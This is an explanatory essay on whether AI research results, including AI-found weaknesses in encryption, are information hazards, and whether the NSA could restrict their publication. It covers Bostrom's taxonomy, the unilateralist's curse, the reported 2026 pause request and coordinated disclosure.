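# AI research results as information hazards, and whether security agencies could restrict their publication

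## What an information hazard is, and what counts as an AI research result

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The standard examples are the design of a nuclear weapon and the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, which are dangerous because of what a reader can do with them. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) research results belong in the same class is a newer question. These results are of two kinds. The first is the mathematics and engineering that companies use to build advanced AI systems. The second is what those systems discover once they run, especially about encryption, the mathematical scrambling that keeps bank transfers and state secrets private. In late 2026, the US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked two leading AI developers to pause work of the second kind, as heise reported in *NSA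 asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* (2026).

American science is open by default. Under a 1985 government policy, quoted in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019), the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The exceptions developed around particular technologies. The Atomic Energy Act makes the design of nuclear weapons secret by default (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026), and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that bear on national security. Congress wrote neither law with AI in mind. Whether a security agency could stop publication of an AI result therefore depends on what harm the result can do and which existing legal power, if any, covers it.

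### Bostrom's definition

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition is broad enough to cover both a film review that gives away the ending and a bomb blueprint. The paper catalogues ways that true information can cause harm, but explicitly leaves aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Bostrom thinks the best response in many cases is to ignore the hazard, so showing that a result is an information hazard is not enough to show that anyone should suppress it.

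Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and four of these forms matter for AI. School offers a harmless example of each. The answer key to an exam is a data hazard, because its specific, detailed content is enough to do the damage. A hint that the geometry problem can be solved by drawing one extra line is an idea hazard, because a good pupil can work out the rest. Telling the class to reread page 90 of a textbook they all own is an attention hazard, because it spoils the test without giving them any new fact. An older pupil who talks his way out of homework is a template hazard, because a younger one watching him may pick up the manner without any explanation. Firms face the same hazard when a competitor copies the way they organise their work.

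Idea and attention hazards are the easiest to underestimate. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can encourage others to try. He adds that an adversary must search through a huge number of possible ways to do harm, and that public worry about one of them shortens the search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme. The fact that information is already public is therefore a weaker defence of publishing it than it may seem.

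A false claim falls outside the definition. A false report that someone had broken the encryption on bank cards could start a panic, but a correction would end it, whereas no correction would help if the report were true. Trade secrets overlap with information hazards, because Bostrom counts the theft of a firm's know-how as an "intellectual property hazard", but the loss falls on the owner. A company may guard a training recipe that would endanger nobody, so its secrecy is poor evidence of public danger. Classification is a formal government decision that information is secret, and it binds those who hold the information under government authority. Officials can classify a harmless memorandum, while Bostrom notes that the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens are in the public domain. He also cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that access to secrets is the main source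 of power for many of the people who decide what stays secret.

Most scientific information that worries governments is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Lewis and colleagues argue that no clear line separates dangerous biology from the rest. Even knowledge of how a common medicine works might help someone to defeat it. Officials have tried to define a narrower class. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, defines an "information hazard of concern" as something that a person could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, the environment or national security. It takes this wording from the US government's definition of "dual use research of concern", in a policy the government has since replaced. According to WHO's *Governance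 of dual-use research* (2025), participants at a meeting of journal publishers and editors found differing definitions an obstacle in practice.

### Four things called an AI research result

The phrase "AI research result" covers at least four kinds of object, and a policy that suits one may be useless for another.

A method for building stronger systems, such as a new training algorithm or the mathematics behind it, is closest to an idea hazard. Any harm would come through a system that a reader later builds with the method, and that reader would also need computers, data and skilled staff. Such harm is hard to forecast. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that the field lacks a strong basis for predicting how the inputs to AI development affect what the finished models can do. Methods are also highly dual-use, since the same improvement in training can serve a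 medical model and a weapons model.

Model weights are the numbers that a trained system has learned, and whoever holds them can run the system without understanding how it works. They are a clear example of a data hazard. They enable any harm the system can do, including harms that nobody thought to test for before release, and the developer cannot recover the file once strangers have copied it. However, weights are probably easier to guard than methods, because an employee can memorize a method but would have to copy the weights.

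Findings about what a system can do are mostly attention hazards. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tests whether large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, help people with little biological training. Its impact statement calls the result an attention hazard because it shows that such people can reach or pass expert level with a model's help. The statement defends publication, arguing that withholding the result would hide a fast-changing risk from those who have to govern it. The paper reports aggregate results without operational detail.

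Withholding information about AI capabilities can make their risks harder to assess. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the biological and chemical risks is highly uncertain because information hazards and weapons treaties push researchers towards harmless proxy tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and because much of the relevant data is classified. Disclosure can also be partial. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of disclosure for an outside review of an AI system: no public information, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies.

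Another kind of result is a discovery that an AI system makes in a field outside AI, which carries the hazards of that field. If a model finds a weakness in a cipher, the result is mathematics that a competent reader can use without AI. The possible harm varies and may be none. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) describes a theoretical method that Anthropic's models found for attacking problems used in encryption. The company said nobody could yet use the method in practice. AI adds the prospect of rediscovery, because another developer can put the same question to a comparable model, and news of the first discovery is a good reason to try.

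### The argument for restriction

Someone who wants an agency to restrict any of these results needs, more or less, the following five premises.

1. The result enables serious harm.
2. Publication adds to that harm.
3. Restriction would work.
4. Someone has the authority to impose it.
5. The gain exceeds the loss to science and to defence.

The argument fails for any result for which one of these premises is false. Disputes over publication since the 1970s, including those over the hydrogen bomb, academic cryptography and the 2011 bird flu papers, have each tested at least one of the premises.

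Whether a result enables serious harm depends on who might use it. Lewis and colleagues note that only something like a large state could build nuclear weapons, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. They suggest thinking of a dangerous project as a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. By that standard, an algorithm that is useless without a vast data centre is a small hazard if criminals obtain it and perhaps a large one if rival states do.

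The second premise concerns what publication changes, which depends on whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this "counterfactual possession" in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publication most helps attackers who are able to apply a result but unable to find it themselves. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate the answers of AI search tools, uses this reasoning. It justifies publication partly by evidence that firms already sell such manipulation, and it withholds the working templates that would make manipulation easier.

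Researchers often go further and say that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this consideration aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That seems right if members of the field can hold one another to a rule, but it is less convincing if some of the likely discoverers work in foreign laboratories that would ignore it.

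Rediscovery also weakens the third premise, because the easier a result is to find again, the less publication adds and the less a restriction can achieve. Suppression may even draw attention to the result. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a loud dispute over a finished paper reveals to bad actors which approach the experts fear, and they would rather have scientists anticipate the hazard before the work begins.

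Scientists can restrict research without official authority. Before the atomic bomb, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard agreed among themselves to withhold results. Perhaps the most important paper they withheld, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), concerned how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Such an agreement binds only those who join it. Official review also has gaps. The American process for reviewing risky biology covered only federally funded work, according to the RAND framework. Any restriction also depends on who decides that a result is hazardous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards can become a cover for "selective opacity", and proposes that a named committee sign a public log entry for each restriction, with a review date.

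The fifth premise is the hardest to assess, because publication can also help defenders. Openness works better for software, because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method, published in 2003, for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. They conclude that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI than in computer security. But their framework deliberately omits the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control of science, so a result that fails their test might still be worth publishing.

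Withholding details of a threat can hinder work on defences against it. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they got permission to publish without its genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues argue that omitting the sequence severely restricted the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories did receive the organism, their tests contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

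### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all five premises hold for a result and everyone who has it means well, it may still be published. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. If ten research groups hold a result whose publication would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 40%, eight times the error rate of any single group. In general, with N groups and an individual error rate p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and with twenty groups it rises to 64%.

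In the paper's model, each agent sees the true value of an action plus a random error, and acts if the sum is positive. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance of a wrong release is roughly one half. No agent is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and that estimate tends to be further above the true value when there are more agents.

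The 40% assumes that the groups err independently, but real research groups read the same papers and may consult the same advisers. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance would be 5%, and if their errors partly overlapped, it would be between 5% and 40%. The 5% is only an illustration, since no one has measured how often laboratories misjudge such things.

The same arithmetic applies when any one reviewer can block publication. If a useful and safe result needs the consent of ten reviewers, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it dangerous, about 40% of such results will never appear. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the same problem, and cite the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A government that responds to the danger of leaks by letting more offices block publication will release fewer dangerous results but also suppress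 more safe ones.

The paper considers several remedies. The groups could pool what they know, but when the information itself is the hazard, sharing it may be the very act in dispute. Each group could publish only if the apparent benefit exceeds a higher threshold. On the paper's assumptions, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two agents and one standard deviation for four. Or all the groups could defer to a majority vote or to an existing institution. A security agency might be such an institution. Having a single decider stops the errors from multiplying, but any bias that decider has then counts in full. The arrangement also works only within one country, and the country with the most favourable view of publication is the one most likely to allow it.

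The main objection to the unilateralist's curse is that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession. They reply that the successes may be more memorable than the failures, and that in deferential ages the curse could have offset excessive caution while still being a curse. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because the historical sample is also skewed in the other direction. Work that a cautious objector wrongly stopped usually leaves no record, so nobody can count it.

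## The NSA's request to pause AI research on cryptography, 2026

On 3 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), neither the NSA nor either company had confirmed or denied the request by the next day. The surrounding events are better documented, because Anthropic, a panel of cryptographers and three government offices issued public statements between 30 November and 2 December.

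### Why a faster algorithm is itself the hazard

Encryption depends on problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes a moment, but someone who sees only 3,233 has to search for the two factors. RSA, which protects much of the internet, uses the same problem with far larger numbers. The common version, RSA-2048, uses a public number with 617 digits, and anyone who found its two prime factors could read the messages it protects. Nobody has proved that the search must be slow. Cryptographers trust RSA because people have looked for a fast method for ordinary computers since the 1970s and nobody has published one.

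Anyone who could follow the steps of a fast enough factoring method would need only a computer to use it against every key of the type it works on. A new training method for AI would need more than that to do harm. In Bostrom's terms, the written factoring method is a data hazard, and the news alone that one exists can be an attention hazard.

New encryption also cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. According to the Associated Press, the NSA said that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. If an adversary copies a diplomatic cable in 2026, that copy is still protected only by the encryption used in 2026, even if the ministry changes its encryption the following year.

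The harm a faster method of breaking encryption can do depends on how much faster it is. A method that cuts the computing time from a trillion years to a billion is a real advance in mathematics, but it is still too slow for an attacker to use. Much of the confusion in November 2026 came from people not distinguishing this kind of advance from one that makes an attack practical.

Quantum computers, which use the behaviour of very small particles to speed up certain calculations, are the long-expected threat to RSA. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s how such a machine could factor large numbers, but nobody has yet built one big enough to break a real key. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should withstand quantum computers too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised several methods. The two relevant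 here are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a shared key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

### From private findings to public rumours

On 28 July Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped develop better attacks on HAWK, an experimental post-quantum signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the cipher AES. Neither result required changes to systems in use. HAWK's developers still withdrew the scheme from NIST's standardisation process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

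On 16 November Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers new results on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The date comes from IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, a German account of the cryptographers' assessment. Other researchers learned of the finding after a mid-month workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), NPR reported in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

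At about the same time, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. The report is based on an internal message reviewed by *The Information*, a technology news outlet. OpenAI has neither confirmed the report nor released the message. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", and the company put its own research on breaking encryption on a "need to know" basis.

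Accounts differ on how far Chen's instruction went. Nieuws.nl's *OpenAI waarschuwt voor AI bij wiskundige vraagstukken*, a Dutch version of a news agency report, describes it as covering mathematical and algorithmic problems generally. The Free Press Journal reports that staff were told not to put cryptography questions to the models or run open-ended research of their own with them, but that OpenAI did not end its cryptography work. This narrower account is more credible because it follows a clarification from the reporter who broke the story.

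The public first learned of the memo on 30 November, after days of rumours. *Nature* speculated about a potentially devastating cryptographic breakthrough in a story on 26 November, according to Knodel's *How to Respond* (2026). The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use. On the 29th Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Many readers took the link as a sign that something had broken. Weis then explained that the group was independent and that he had not been making an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

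The order of the rumours is fairly clear because these posts and articles are public. Nothing published since supports the most alarming rumour, that Anthropic had broken RSA, but it still reached Congress. Hours before Anthropic published, two Democratic House members, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with both companies and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

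### Anthropic's four papers and why the attack is impractical

Anthropic released four papers on lattices on the evening of 30 November. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the crossings on squared paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the sender hides a message by moving slightly off a grid point, and a reader without the key has to work out which point the sender started from. This is easy in two dimensions but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in hundreds. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *structured* lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes them more efficient but also gives an attacker something more to exploit.

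The main paper describes an algorithm for quantum computers that solves some of these problems "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the problem is large enough. Suppose an old method takes 2^n steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes n^20. At n = 10, the old method needs about a thousand steps and the new one a hundred billion billion. At n = 200, the new method is faster by a factor of more than a hundred trillion. If everybody uses keys of size 10, the new method is a mathematical discovery but doesn't make their keys easier to break.

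Anthropic said the new method is still dramatically slower than existing ones at the key sizes in use, and that it had tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces the statement in full. Anthropic added that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

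Outside experts checked the company's reassurance about its own result. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. IT-Administrator reports that the group found even 2^1000 quantum operations would come nowhere near breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. The number 2^1000 has 302 digits, while a machine performing a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have reached a total with only 36 digits. NPR gives the same figure as a number of quantum bits, the basic components of a quantum computer, rather than operations, but either quantity is far out of reach.

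Choosing longer keys does not make the attack more feasible. Both standards build their keys from blocks of a fixed size, 256, and gain strength by using more blocks, while the attack gains its advantage only when the blocks themselves get larger. The group therefore advised users to choose the highest security level each application can support and to continue moving to post-quantum encryption. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the group argued that delay would prolong reliance on older systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. The internet company Cloudflare also called the research "purely theoretical" in a separate analysis, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

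The review group expects others to improve the attack soon and could not rule out that improvements will eventually matter for real systems. So its verdict covers only the method as it stood on 30 November.

### The official warning and the reports of 3 December

On 2 December, two days after the papers came out, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director published a joint statement on the NSA's website about a separate matter. The three offices confirmed that American developers of "super intelligence", the statement's term for the most advanced AI, had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices had assessed the matter with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat".

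The NSA issued its own, more urgent advisory the same day. It told those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. It also told them to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved for such networks, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. The NSA did not claim in its guidance that anyone has broken those methods. It allowed RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap and left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

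The agencies named no companies or algorithms, as Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*. An unnamed US official told *Wall Street Journal* reporters that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried their report. The *Financial Times* also reported that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the disclosures told that newspaper that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048. The agencies have confirmed that an undisclosed finding exists, but the claim that it is separate from the lattice papers rests on unnamed sources in two newspapers, and the public does not know what the finding is.

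Late on 2 December, eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, said in a joint statement that they strongly supported the government's guidance. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists all eight and quotes a mathematical cryptographer, Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote on social media that his company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not yet give all the details.

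The *New York Times* then reported the pause request on 3 December. It said the NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours about Anthropic began. It also said the NSA had spent months running its own AI-assisted tests of cryptographic standards and was keeping the results closely guarded.

Accounts differ on how many outlets reported the request. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, writes that the *Financial Times* also reported it, whereas Faisal attributes the story to unnamed sources in a single outlet. Cornelißen also writes that OpenAI's internal restrictions came before the request. Nobody has published the date of the request, so readers cannot check that order or tell whether one led to the other.

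### A request without a known order behind it

If the reports are right, the NSA made a request and did not issue an order. No account mentions a classification decision, a secrecy order or a licence requirement. In that case, OpenAI and Anthropic were free to refuse, and an employee who published a result anyway would not have broken the law by ignoring the request, although employees with security clearances may have separate duties. The agency had also tried voluntary arrangements with academic cryptographers around 1980.

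The reported request differs from a request to withhold a paper because it applies to the research itself. A company that agrees not to publish still knows the result and can warn the people it affects, but if it stops the research, it may have no result to warn them about. The second half of the request, the small team, would let some research continue but would determine who hears of it, with the NSA among the first.

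That position matters because a weakness that nobody else knows about endangers the American communications the NSA protects and helps the agency break foreign ones. No report suggests that the agency wanted the findings for espionage, and its public call for faster upgrades would make little sense if it were trying to keep everyone on breakable systems. Still, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, an institution that makes such decisions alone has no second opinion to correct its bias.

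It is harder to judge whether the companies felt free to refuse. A government that buys from a company and regulates it can put more pressure on that company than the wording of a request suggests. In June two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. That month the government had also used an export order against two Anthropic models. Both companies therefore knew that officials might follow a request with an order, though nobody has reported that the NSA threatened one.

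The companies, however, may have wanted much the same thing as the agency. Chen's memo, if authentic, shows that OpenAI restricted the work for its own reasons, and Anthropic had voluntarily given the government drafts of its lattice papers. If so, the request is weak evidence of what an agency could impose on an unwilling company.

Anthropic also published the lattice papers after the reported date of the request, with the government's knowledge. As far as outsiders can tell, then, the request did not work as a general ban on publishing about cryptography. The papers may have fallen outside it, or officials may have seen no harm in releasing an attack that nobody can carry out. The reports do not establish which explanation is correct or mention whether either company agreed to pause.

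### The case for delay: replacing encryption takes years

Replacing a cipher takes far longer than fixing a program, because thousands of products contain their own copies of it. MeriTalk cites the security company QuSecure as saying that an organisation has to separately update each application and device that ships with its own cryptography. Some devices check their firmware with a method fixed in the hardware, so their owners may have to buy new equipment.

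American federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods of agreeing on keys, until the end of 2031 to do the same for digital signatures on those systems, and until 2035 to convert most of the rest. Some companies want to move faster. In March, Google recommended finishing by 2029, as Sabin reports, and Cloudflare now aims to convert all its products and internal systems by 2027. According to Coin Insider, Cloudflare says post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human traffic that reaches its network.

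The longer a practical attack stays unknown, the more of this work can be finished. When the attack comes out, a bank loses only what it still sends under the old cipher, so a bank that has already switched loses nothing. This argument is strong if the weakness is serious, the affected system can be replaced, and the people replacing it know that they should hurry. The joint statement and the NSA's advisory were an attempt to tell those people to hurry without revealing the weakness.

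The argument does not obviously support a pause in research. If a company stops looking for weaknesses, the owners of vulnerable systems get more time only if nobody else is looking. Otherwise they get no extra time and lose the warning that a friendly discoverer would have given them.

### The chance that someone else finds it

How long a secret of this kind lasts depends on how likely others are to find it. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else discovers the same weakness, the chance that someone finds it within a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. The chance passes one half during the seventh month. For a monthly chance p, the chance of rediscovery within t months is 1 − (1 − p)^t, which is the formula for the unilateralist's curse with t months in place of N groups.

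The federal deadline for migrating the most important systems is about 48 months after December 2026. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a month, the chance that a secret lasts until then is well under 1%. At 2% a month it is about 38%, and at 1.4% it is about even. Secrecy can therefore protect systems during an emergency replacement that takes a few months, but it can protect them through the whole migration only if rediscovery is very unlikely.

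The 10% is an illustration. Nobody has measured the rate for weaknesses in ciphers, and it would not stay constant, because models improve and news of a discovery encourages others to look. Recent experience with ordinary software suggests that the rate may be high. In October the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, issued emergency repairs for two critical flaws. The Free Press Journal reports that researchers at the security firm Calif had found the flaws with an OpenAI model, and that the firm Wiz had found them separately. The two teams found the same flaws at nearly the same time, but the example does not give a rate for ciphers, because breaking a well-studied cipher is presumably much harder than finding a programming error.

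The same arithmetic applies to weaknesses that nobody has found yet. If five laboratories each have a 2% monthly chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is about 70%. If two of them stop, it falls to about 52%, but any discovery will then come from one of the remaining three, which may include a foreign government or a criminal group that will not report what it finds. The value of a pause therefore depends on whether the laboratories that agree to it are the most likely to find a weakness or merely the most cooperative. The three government offices expect such capabilities to spread to cybercriminals and American adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

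A pause on "cryptography research" would also be hard to confine to cryptography. IT-Administrator mentions recent structured-lattice attacks that run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. A mathematician could work on that conjecture without thinking about encryption. If such results help people break codes, an agency trying to prevent this would have to either leave a large gap in the pause or restrict a good deal of ordinary mathematics.

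### What defenders lose when research stops or stays secret

Cryptographers trust a cipher because capable people have tried to break it and failed. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT and a member of the review group, told NPR that those with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would do more to make people trust it. The HAWK case supports his view, since the scheme's developers withdrew it while it was still a candidate, so nobody had to remove it from millions of devices.

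Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, another member of the group, wants laboratories to publish their failed attacks too. In an opinion article of 20 November, he asked them to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and enough computing time to test widely used ciphers. Coin Insider reports that he argued people may abandon a cipher needlessly if they do not know how AI performs against it. A research pause stops failed attacks as well as successful ones, so it leaves people without evidence that would let them keep using a sound cipher with confidence.

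Designers quickly put the lattice papers to use. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, observed that the attack did not affect some alternative methods. He urged researchers to find new mathematical foundations for systems that compute on encrypted data, at least as a backup. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, took the papers as support for using signatures that avoid lattices. Neither could have drawn these conclusions from a warning that named no algorithm. People who must decide in December 2026 which of their systems to convert first likewise cannot draw such conclusions from the undisclosed finding.

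Partial secrecy can alarm people even when the secret turns out to be harmless. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft of the lattice papers, publicly assured owners of Bitcoin and Ethereum that the result did not affect them. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left such reassurance to people like him. His complaint seems fair. Anthropic could have said several days earlier that its result threatened no system in use, and saying so would not have helped an attacker.

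The official warning raises a harder version of the problem. By confirming that AI had found something about cryptography in current use, the government told every other laboratory and intelligence service that the search was worthwhile. It presumably judged that faster upgrades justified giving this hint. That may be right, but the hint made the remaining secret less valuable than it was on 1 December.

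### Telling defenders first

Security researchers already hold back dangerous findings through a practice called coordinated disclosure. The discoverer privately tells the people who maintain the affected system, who check the finding and prepare a fix. The details are published after users have installed it. Coin Insider reports that an AI scan in October found a flaw that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and that the developers confirmed it and released fixes before anyone described it publicly.

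Ciphers fit this practice less well, because no single maintainer can repair one for everybody. The Free Press Journal gives the example of banks, which have to test any change with their payment processors before attackers can use the weakness. Many people need to know about a break, and each person told makes a leak more likely. The Cryptography Incident Review Group exists partly to manage this problem, and its members offer to advise discoverers on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. In Anthropic's case, two weeks passed between the first private sharing and publication, and the rumours started during that time.

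Some delay is also necessary to find out whether a result is true. Claude needed about a week to develop its attack on weakened AES in the summer, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. OpenAI withheld its proof concerning Yang-Mills theory, a part of mathematical physics, because of concern about the proof's correctness rather than security. This kind of delay ends when the checking is finished, and the delay in coordinated disclosure ends when users have installed the repair, but nobody has reported what would end the pause that the NSA requested.

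Cryptography offers a way to make a warning believable without giving away the method. If a laboratory claims that it can factor large numbers quickly, a sceptic can multiply two secret primes and hand over only the product. If the laboratory returns the two primes within the hour, it has shown that it has a method without revealing it. This test fails for an attack that needs a quantum computer, because nobody has a machine to run it on. The laboratory could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, it could prove that it has a list of quantum operations, no longer than a given length, that produces correct answers on test problems.

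In December 2026, outsiders had to take the seriousness of the undisclosed finding on trust, because agencies and companies gave no evidence. A zero-knowledge proof would have let outsiders check which cipher was affected and roughly what resources an attack would require, so they could have decided what to upgrade first. But it would not have helped anyone design a replacement, since a designer needs to know why the old cipher failed, and it would have let rival laboratories learn for certain that a method of a given power exists, which is a stronger hint than anything the NSA gave them.

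## The claim that government could classify the mathematics behind AI, 2024

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz say Biden administration officials told them in 2024 that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to mathematics. That would be a much greater power than the NSA reportedly used two years later. The two men run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies. Andreessen gave this account in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a podcast episode released on 16 July 2024 in which they backed Donald Trump for president.

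Their account leaves open whether the officials were right about the law. The answer is fairly clear under American classification rules, which let the government classify mathematics that it owns, pays for or controls, but give it no power over a private mathematician who has no connection with it.

### The account and the replies

As Andreessen tells it, the remark came during an argument about Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report their largest training runs. The investors objected that regulating the technology, rather than its uses, might end in a ban on some kinds of higher mathematics. Fortune reported the podcast the next day and quoted the reply, which Andreessen called "verbatim", that the classified physics research had "vanished" and that the officials would classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said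 he could not tolerate linear algebra becoming a state secret. Linear algebra is the mathematics of large tables of numbers. Universities teach it to first-year students, and AI systems use it for most of their calculations.

The pair said they had met Biden's chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes that passage of the podcast, which does not identify who made the remark.

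Andreessen repeated the story that December in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. In this version, which is only conditional, the officials said that if they decided they needed to, they would do to the mathematics underneath AI what they had done to physics. The two versions agree in substance but differ in wording, so at least one is a paraphrase.

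Andreessen had also said that officials wanted to limit AI to two or three large companies under government control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed this on the same podcast soon afterwards. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard anything of the kind. Weiss did not ask him about classifying mathematics. Altman also had a reason to reject the story, because OpenAI would have been one of the favoured companies.

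In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI. Klein mentioned Andreessen's criticism and asked what the administration thought anyone should do about AI. Buchanan said that officials should understand a technology before they act on it, and he defended export controls on chips. In that answer, he neither confirmed nor denied the remark about mathematics.

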